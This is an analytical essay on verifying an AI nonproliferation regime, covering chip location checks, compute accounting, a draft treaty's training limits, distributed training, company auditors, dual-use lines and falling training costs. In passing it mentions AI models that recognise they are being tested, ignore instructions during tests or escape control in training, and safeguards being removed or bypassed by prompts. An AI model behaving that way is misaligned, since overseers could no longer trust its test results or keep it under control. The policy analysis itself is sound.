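If a chip replies to a landmark within 1 millisecond, it is at most 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther from the landmark. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, because its replies to a landmark there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which carry signals at 300 kilometres per millisecond, and put the limit for a 1-millisecond reply at 150 kilometres.

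Honest owners may struggle to pass the test, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500. IAPS expects chips to often reply too slowly to prove where they are, perhaps more than half the time under the strictest assumptions. Inspectors could correct for the usual delays, but a smuggler with a private fibre line could then cheat the test. Placing landmarks close to the data centres would help more.

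Timing shows only that a device holding the chip's key is near the landmark. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A cheap device in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips.

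Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies already check where data is stored by timing replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Inspectors could use it to decide cheaply which buyers to investigate, since a chip that stopped replying would be a reason for a visit. It would not work against a government prepared to take chips apart.

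### What the chips computed

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes several ways to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

One resembles the IAEA's bookkeeping. The data centre's operator declares every calculation it runs. Inspectors repeat a sample of them on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. This confirms that the declared work is real, but the operator might have left something out. Inspectors therefore use power meters to estimate how much the chips calculated in total, and compare:

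unexplained compute = total estimated from power use − declared compute

As with nuclear material, the measurement error determines how much a cheat could hide. Researchers still have to work out how much power a given calculation should use, and how to detect code and data designed to fool the sample checks.

Inspectors could also attach devices that copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the operator's declarations. Some of these devices could work with existing chips, but their designers have not yet shown that anyone can reliably reconstruct a calculation from that traffic.

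Chips could also provide evidence of what they have run. Some already have secure boot, which checks at start-up that nobody has altered their software, and could be made to log what they run. Manufacturers added such features to protect customers from hackers, so the chips may not be secure against a government that owns them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with each AI chip. It would confirm what the chip had done, could block forbidden uses, and would disable the device if someone tampered with it.

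This technology is still only a proposal, and rival governments would have to trust whoever built it. The paper cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. It suggests, among other things, fitting each device with two guarantee processors made by rival blocs and stopping the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but less than a 10 percent chance if the batch was only 100. Sampling would protect much better against a secret data centre running on compromised chips than against the theft of a model, which might take only one such chip.

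Slowing the connections between chips is a simpler method that may be useful sooner. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does. Scher and colleagues suggest fitting a data centre with slow network cables, so that it could run existing models but not train new ones. This would work only as long as training still needs fast connections.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a government could probably circumvent both the chip-based methods and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that on-chip mechanisms robust enough to work against a state trying to evade detection would take two to five years to develop. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. Until the technology is ready, they would keep inspectors on site and have operators switch off any chips whose use the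 inspectors could not verify.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable can detect harm from an AI system in advance. This objection is weaker against limits on how much compute a developer may use, because inspectors can measure electricity and chips. But they could confirm that a model stayed under the limit and still not know whether it was safe.

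### Finding a banned training run

The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would face no oversight. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous model. The limit is about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and they count 50 to 100 existing models above it.

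In the earlier example, a 10²⁶ FLOP run needed about 29,000 chips for 100 days. On the same assumptions, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would need about 290 chips for 100 days. About 117 would be enough if, as Scher and colleagues assume, the chips calculate faster by using lower-precision numbers and spend less time waiting.

A run this small is hard to find. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal only the larger data centres. Scher and colleagues think finding a site with 100,000 chips is easy and finding one with 10,000 is probably not much harder. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Before cooling, 290 chips draw about 370 kilowatts, roughly four times as much as a secret centrifuge plant might need. Lowering the limit a hundredfold therefore removes most of the advantage AI inspectors would have had over nuclear inspectors.

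A lower compute limit also makes errors in counting chips matter more. In a data centre of 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error could hide 1,000, which would take years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only 29 days to complete one of 10²⁴.

The draft tries to make up for this with its limit on unregistered clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Police and tax authorities could look for larger hidden clusters by checking sales records and questioning technicians who build data centres. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives its members that right, but none has ever used it.

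### Training spread over many sites

A developer could evade the limit on clusters by splitting a training run across many small ones. A site with 16 H100s would not have to register, and 19 such sites would supply the 290 chips. On Scher and colleagues' own assumptions, eight sites would be enough, and the chips for them would cost about $4 million.

These figures assume that the sites lose no time waiting for one another. But the chips in a training run must repeatedly combine their results, which is quick inside one building but slow over the internet. Developers have found ways to exchange results less often. In 2024, Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used machines in several countries to train a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). By a common rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval under the draft but 6 percent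 of the amount it bans.

Scher and colleagues anticipate this. Their draft treats chips as one cluster if they work on the same task, wherever they are, or if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It limits the memory of unregistered clusters, which makes it harder for each site to hold a large model. It also bans research into training methods designed for scattered sites. These rules would make a distributed run illegal but not much easier to find, since each site would look like an ordinary small server room. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records or an informant.

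*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that governments could still oversee the most powerful models even though small amounts of unregistered compute would probably remain available to malicious users. This argument is plausible for a limit near the frontier, because a secret developer would need hundreds of small sites or more, but much less so for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

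### Research that fits on one server

The draft agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would steadily weaken any limit on training compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms inspectors could use to enforce such restrictions.

The main obstacle is that the research can require little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, which fit in one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

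Some evidence suggests that inspections could still expose secret research. Developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger test. If it ran that test in a registered data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice an unfamiliar method. They would miss it if the team used its own hidden chips.

People may be easier to watch than servers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward those who report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between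 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees that their organisation is doing no banned research could all start quickly. The signed statements would not stop a competent cheat. Checking what chips are doing would require much more development. All these methods would become less effective if AI systems took over most of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might talk. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, as Baker considered secret facilities the hardest in the nuclear case.

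### Auditors inside a few companies

If only five to ten companies can build frontier models, governments might not need to count chips worldwide. They could instead place auditors inside those companies with access to code, research plans, safety tests and staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors need no new hardware, and they can learn things that power meters can't record, such as whether a model ignored instructions during a test and what the company did about it. They would therefore be well placed to address concerns that a leading developer will lose control of its own system.

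Scher includes auditors among the 28 mechanisms but does not treat them as sufficient. A few people cannot read all the code that a large company writes, so Scher proposes that AI systems screen it for banned research. Auditors would have to check that the screening covered everything and that nobody had tricked it. They could also test the company's models, but a good result proves little if a model can recognise that it is being tested.

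Auditors see only the work done inside the companies that admit them. A government that wanted to cheat could move the work to a military laboratory, as Iraq moved its enrichment to undeclared sites. Deciding which companies to audit also requires knowing who has large numbers of chips. The list of companies to audit will grow if frontier models become cheaper to build.

Auditors could therefore be enough for a country that mainly wants to supervise its own leading developers over the next few years. Rival states that suspect each other of secret projects would also need to account for chips. The draft agreement provides for both, with American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations and inspectors in data centres. Governments could send in auditors first while they build the chip register, because every year of unrecorded chip sales makes the initial count harder.

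## Separating peaceful from dangerous uses

A nuclear inspector checks whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. An inspector at an AI company would need a rule for telling peaceful use from dangerous use, and many critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that anyone can write one.

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the resemblance ends there. A power reactor runs on fuel that is useless in a bomb, so a government can permit the reactor and forbid bomb material. But the same AI model that helps chemists find a new drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could write disinformation. If Klyman and Piliero are right, even a government that controlled every chip and every model would not know which ones to allow.

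### Most of the work comes before reactor grade

Reactor fuel is clearly distinct from bomb material, but the same enrichment plants can make both. Uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, cannot explode in any quantity. But the centrifuges that produced it could go on to make bomb material, and reaching 4.5 percent already takes most of the enrichment work needed.

Engineers measure this effort as separative work. They assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

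V(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) × ln((1 − *x*) / *x*)

The work an enrichment plant does is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the uranium it started with. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium takes about 193 units of work if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The table shows the share of that work completed at each enrichment level, and how much uranium at that level a plant would need to make the kilogram.

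| Enrichment | Example | Share of the work done | Needed for 1 kg at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Level Iran reportedly planned to offer in February 2026 | 54% | 113 kg |
| 3.67% | Limit in the 2015 agreement with Iran | 73% | 30 kg |
| 4.5% | Fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor | 76% | 24 kg |
| 20% | Where the IAEA's "highly enriched" begins | 92% | 4.6 kg |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 98% | 1.5 kg |

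The early steps of enrichment take the most work because natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. A plant removes about 119 of those uranium-238 atoms to reach 4.5 percent uranium-235, and only about 21 more to reach 90 percent.

Some countries promise not to enrich uranium in their nuclear agreements with the United States, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. Klyman and Piliero write that countries with such agreements generally make this promise, but Japan and Brazil have agreements and enrich uranium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits this under inspection, so governments have to negotiate the line between peaceful and military use of an enrichment plant.

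### The dispute over Iran's enrichment

The 2015 nuclear agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years, capped its stock of enriched uranium and lifted sanctions in return. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent.

In February 2026, weeks before the present war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that "zero enrichment can never be accepted by us", according to Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*. American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent limits. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* described the plan Iranian officials were preparing in response. Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years, then enrich only to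 1.5 percent for medical research and dilute its highly enriched uranium in stages. A small stock at 1.5 percent would be of little use for a bomb, so the quantity a country may keep matters as much as the enrichment level.

Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported that by June the talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, Iran's uranium stockpile, the dismantling of nuclear sites and short-notice inspections, but new attacks then put the talks in doubt. In November the broadcaster Al Arabiya, quoted in 1news.az's *Media*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington would accept enrichment up to 3.67 percent under a plan from Qatar and Pakistan. Neither the US nor Iran appears to have confirmed this. That month Iran's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief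 Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

The two sides also disagree about what to discuss first. Gulf News' *Iran says Qatar offered no new proposal, only ‘unacceptable ideas’* reported that Washington wants the nuclear programme on the agenda from the start, while Tehran wants an end to the naval blockade and oil sanctions. In early December, Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to open channels to Tehran, but Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that no direct talks were planned.

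Inspectors cannot say where Iran's nuclear material is. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026) puts the 60 percent stock at 972 pounds (about 440 kilograms), which contains roughly ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. The IAEA has never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the strikes. Iran says inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat.

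The Iranian dispute weakens Klyman and Piliero's contrast but does not remove it. The limit on uranium enrichment has moved from 3.67 percent to zero and perhaps back, depending on who was negotiating. But all sides agree on what 3.67 percent means, and a laboratory can check the enrichment level from a speck of dust. The equivalent for AI would be a quantity that rival governments could both measure, even if they disagreed about the limit.

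### Possible dividing lines for AI

Training compute comes closest to separating peaceful from dangerous uses, because it is a single number that inspectors can estimate from chips and electricity. But a small model can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a drug-discovery model that normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. They made it reward toxicity instead, and in less than six hours on the company's own server it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and making a weapon takes much more than predicting a toxic molecule. Training such a model almost certainly took a tiny fraction of the compute in any threshold that regulators have proposed.

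President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, to cover small biological models. A drug-discovery model trained on chemical structures would have fallen outside that category. Each exception like this also makes the rule depend on what a model is for, which a compute limit was meant to avoid.

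Regulators could instead test what a model can do, such as find flaws in software, and restrict any model that scores above a set level. But some very capable tools help defenders more than attackers. Security engineers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan note in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and that anyone can download them. A strict capability limit would have restricted fuzzers, even though defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

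The fuzzer precedent is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person usually still has to turn the crash into an attack. A model that did both would help unskilled attackers much more. Testing could establish that a model had this ability, but not whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, because that depends on how quickly owners repair vulnerable systems.

Restricting the type of customer resembles nuclear suppliers selling only to governments that accept inspection. But there are fewer than 200 governments, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release. Suppose a developer offers its best model for finding software flaws only to organisations it has vetted. A large bank would pass easily. A small hospital without security staff might hire a freelance consultant, whose application could look much like a criminal's. Turning the consultant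 away would leave the hospital exposed, but accepting such applications would let some criminals through. The developer could ask the hospital to prove that it owns the network the consultant will test. That would help with software, but a biologist has no equivalent way to prove that an experiment is harmless.

Safeguards on a model's answers try to separate peaceful from dangerous uses one request at a time. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters to catch what gets through. But a student might ask how drugs block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears a chemical signal between nerve cells. Nerve agents kill by blocking this enzyme, and donepezil, a common treatment for Alzheimer's disease, blocks it reversibly at safe doses. Refusing every question about the enzyme would obstruct ordinary medical research, but answering them all would eventually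 help someone with bad intentions.

The developer could look for clues about the person asking. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention giving a chatbot access to a user's web search history. They count this as a form of nonproliferation because it moves a decision from the user to the developer. Such access would also expose the private records of many honest people to identify a few dishonest ones. Klyman and Piliero point out that fine-tuning (further training) can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Safeguards on answers are therefore much stronger when customers reach the model through the developer's servers and the developer controls any fine-tuning than when customers hold the weights themselves.

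Lawmakers can also draw the line at intent, as the United States did with instructions for making bombs. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on them. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, its first draft covered any such information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Such a rule leaves ordinary users alone, but it punishes people after they have acted and does little to stop someone who doesn't fear prison.

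Used together, these lines would stop many careless or unskilled people, since a criminal would have to both pass the vetting and get past the filters. But each one blocks some legitimate users and lets some dangerous ones through.

### What the restrictions cost

A country that gives up enrichment can still buy reactor fuel, so its electricity users lose almost nothing. Restricting a general-purpose model affects everyone who would have used it, including doctors and programmers who pose no danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can reliably quantify those lost benefits. That makes the losses hard to weigh, but it also means critics of restriction cannot show that they exceed the harm prevented.

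"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation would concentrate the market. If many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. The essay compares this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread quickly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The comparison fits hosted models slightly less well, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once. The Blaster worm of August 2003, by contrast, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in July, but many owners had not installed the update. Developers can still correct only the flaws they know how to fix, and nobody has found a complete defence against prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

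If only a few companies can build the best models, safety research could also slow, because only their own researchers would have the deep access needed to study those models. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring companies to give outside researchers access. Kapoor and Narayanan list legal protection for safety research among the measures that both sides of the debate support, but the US government has not yet acted on it.

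Their main worry is that nonproliferation is brittle. It depends on one chokepoint, so a leak of model weights or a cheaper way to train models could defeat it suddenly, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. The nuclear system has survived several failures of this kind, including A. Q. Khan's sale of centrifuge designs, partly because each buyer still needed years to build a plant. Anyone who obtained leaked weights could use them as soon as they had enough chips to run the model. This is a good reason to also invest in vaccines, software repair and other defences, but not necessarily to abandon the chokepoint.

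Governments may find it harder to do both than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the executive branch can restrict a few companies by itself, while stronger defences need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. An administration under pressure might therefore choose restrictions, even if it believes better defences would do more good.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

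The May 2026 essay answers the American journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify "extraordinary" government regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan set out three marks of such an intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, not harm that has already occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would also work.
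- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral powers.

In their view, an intervention needn't have all of these marks to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They regard American export controls on chips as modest, because governments routinely restrict sensitive exports. They also consider voluntary testing before a model's release modest, and think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare. Licences for each new model and restrictions on open-weight models would be much more extraordinary.

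By these standards, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is fairly extraordinary, because it is precautionary and restricts states that have never threatened anyone. But it lacks the third mark, because governments negotiated it openly and joined by their own legal procedures. An AI treaty could be adopted in the same way, but an emergency order against a single company could not.

The second mark depends on which danger a government fears. If it fears criminal misuse, restricting the developer burdens a company that did not commit the crime. If it fears loss of control, the restriction falls on the party directly responsible, because the developer built the system that might escape. Kapoor and Narayanan's test is therefore less demanding for a rule against building uncontrollable systems than for a rule against selling useful but risky ones. The first rule would still be precautionary, because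 no developer has yet lost control of a system in the sense of being unable to stop it.

They also ask anyone who favours extraordinary measures to say where the measures would stop, including whether open-weight models would be allowed and whether researchers would need permission to move abroad. They argue that nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years, but that other powerful digital technologies will follow AI and each could prompt demands for new restrictions. They recall that the US government eventually gave up most of its attempt to control encryption software. It is reasonable to ask where the measures would stop, but governments can limit a power without foreseeing every use of it, for example by giving a law an expiry date.

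### Restricting only the leading developers

Supporters of nonproliferation can answer much of this by pointing out that they want to restrict only a handful of companies. The nuclear system similarly puts tight controls on enrichment and reprocessing that households using nuclear electricity never notice. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have left projects below a threshold free of licences and audits. Perhaps five to ten companies can build frontier models, so a government could inspect their training runs and let hospitals, universities and small businesses use the finished models as they liked.

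This reply works best for the risk of losing control of an AI system. A system that escapes during training or internal testing does so before any customer has used it. To prevent such an escape, the regulator has to judge only whether the developer can keep the system under control, without separating peaceful customers from dangerous ones.

The reply fails when the danger comes from customers. A company might pass every inspection and then sell a model that helps a user make a weapon. To prevent this, the regulator would have to restrict who can use the model or what it can answer, which would raise the same difficulties as the hospital and student examples. The reply also fails for small specialised models, because the drug-discovery company would never have been on a list of frontier developers.

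It also depends on setting the threshold high enough to affect only a few companies. Dozens of existing models exceed the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so that limit would stop many more companies from building new models of that size. A regulator could choose a higher limit and raise it as the frontier advances, but each increase would allow models that the regulator had restricted a year or two earlier, even if society was no better prepared for them.

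## The falling cost of a given capability

A regulator who limits the size of training runs has to keep deciding whether to move the limit. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year as developers find more efficient methods, which is a reason to lower the limit. The compute that leading developers use keeps rising because they put the savings into training better models, which is a reason to raise it. Critics of nonproliferation tend to cite the first trend and its defenders the second, although both are real.

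*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) named two effects of any gain in efficiency. The access effect brings an existing capability within reach of more people, and the performance effect lets those who already have the resources go further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applied the idea to compute. In its model, the developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it after further gains in efficiency, when the leader has already moved well beyond it.

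According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because chips have improved. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

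The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example, with 29,000 chips working for 100 days, would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49 percent more computing power each year (Epoch's figure since 2023), a newcomer could match the original model after three years for about $1.6 million. By then, the leading developers would be spending about $6 billion on a run if their costs kept growing at the present rate.

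The regulator would then have to either lower the limit from 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep covering the same capability, or raise it to about 10²⁸ to keep covering only the leaders.

### Why the cost falls

Better chips are the simplest reason the cost falls, and the one that export controls can affect. A developer that cannot buy the newest chips misses much of the gain in computing power per dollar, but it can still use better algorithms, which are often published.

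Some algorithms have mattered far more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested past innovations by training small models with and without them. Switching from an older design, which read text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 percent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. The gains also grew with scale, from about 6-fold in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold in one thirty times larger. If that pattern holds at larger scales, which the experiments were too small to test, the compute needed for a capability falls fastest for the capabilities that need the most. Because progress is concentrated in a few changes, a regulator also cannot count on compute needs falling smoothly. A limit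 might hold for several years and then fail quickly after one discovery.

Better training data is another cause. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), researcher Anson Ho points out that a tenfold efficiency gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain came from replacing raw web pages with carefully filtered, often machine-generated text. If he is right, a newcomer's problem is increasingly to get good data, which is much easier to copy than a chip.

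Finally, newcomers imitate the leaders. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth attempting and may learn how to do it from that company's publications. They can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's model. This is why latecomers can cut their costs faster than the leaders improve their own methods.

### Three times a year, or sixty

Estimates of the rate of decline vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14 months), or fell almost threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run, and not the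 later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. The paper also found that increases in compute had contributed even more to performance than better algorithms had.

Parker Whitfill later objected that their method treats every developer as equally skilled at any given time. Ho accepts that correcting this might make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

For a newer estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

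capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model's capability gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data behind it. Models in one generation of Meta's Llama series share the same methods, so *k* can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a generation. The average across three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

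That result depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama generations alone imply improvement by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, the third implies 20, and the uncertainty ranges from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and Denain's group also left out models that they believed had learned from a larger model's outputs. That makes sense for measuring progress in algorithms, but a newcomer can use that shortcut.

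*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least compute anyone had used so far to train a model that reached it. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his judgment of which scores had the best data was about 60-fold. He also compared two Alibaba models. The newer one, released seven and a half months after the older one, scored higher and took about a tenth of the compute to train.

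Scher's method has weaknesses. The rates for individual scores run from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a single model trained with unusually high or low compute can shift them. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks. And many recent models use more compute on each answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it is. Still, a critic who raised several of these objections in effect predicted a 13-fold reduction in the least compute needed to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Scher predicted a 20-fold reduction, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Either reduction would put a model of that quality well under the 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold in the draft treaty that Scher helped to write.

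Some estimates are lower. Hans Gundlach, who worked on the experiments on past innovations, put the rate at about 1.6 times a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holding data and model size fixed. Ho's own best guess in 2026, counting all stages of training, was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

The catch-up rate matters most for nonproliferation, because a newcomer will use every shortcut it can find, but it is also the least certain of the rates. The table applies each rate to the example run of 29,000 chips, with its length held at 100 days. The last column shows when the run would need only 16 chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered.

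| Fall in compute needed | Basis | Chips after one year | Chips after three years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times a year | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 18,000 | 7,100 | 16 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 9,700 | 1,100 | 7 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 4,800 | 130 | 4 |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 1,800 | 7 | under 3 |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 480 | less than 1 | under 2 |

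The bottom rows are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that such rates last for three years, and a large model might not fit in the memory of a few chips. But even at a rate of 3 times a year, a run that once needed one of the world's larger data centres would three years later need only a cluster that many universities could afford. Inspectors confident of finding a cluster of 29,000 chips would then have to find one of 1,100, about the size at which Scher and colleagues become unsure that anyone could.

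### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek became the best-known example of falling costs in early 2025, when people contrasted the roughly $6 million it reported for training its V3 model with the far larger budgets of American companies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training run, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and excludes earlier research and test runs comparing designs and data.

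The chip time is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, from the size of the model and its training data. The price is the weaker part of the comparison because DeepSeek also had to have the chips. At $30,000 each, a typical price for the similar H100, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million. Research can also cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 article reporting that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on compute for research and development.

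DeepSeek later reported that its R1 model, which works through problems step by step before answering, cost $294,000 to train, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That figure covers only the extra training, because R1 started from V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

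*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours, about 11 times as many as V3, even though it was trained on H100s, which have faster connections between chips. Much of that difference may reflect Meta's methods. Scher's critic said Meta was widely believed to have used a great deal of compute on the model to make up for inefficient methods. A comparison with the most efficient American models would be fairer, but their developers rarely publish their training compute.

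The omitted research costs matter a great deal for judging how much money DeepSeek needed, but less for judging what the next developer will need, because DeepSeek published its methods and a follower can skip many of the failed experiments. The size of the cluster also poses a problem for export controls, because even the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is almost five times the number in DeepSeek's cluster.

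### A fixed level, or a place at the front

Falling costs eventually defeat nonproliferation if AI systems become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because chip controls can only delay the point at which many people can build one. If the danger instead comes from one actor being ahead of another, the controls can keep working as long as the leader keeps its advantage in compute, because efficiency gains help the leader too.

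The American lead has lasted so far. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, while the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. American companies also have far more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

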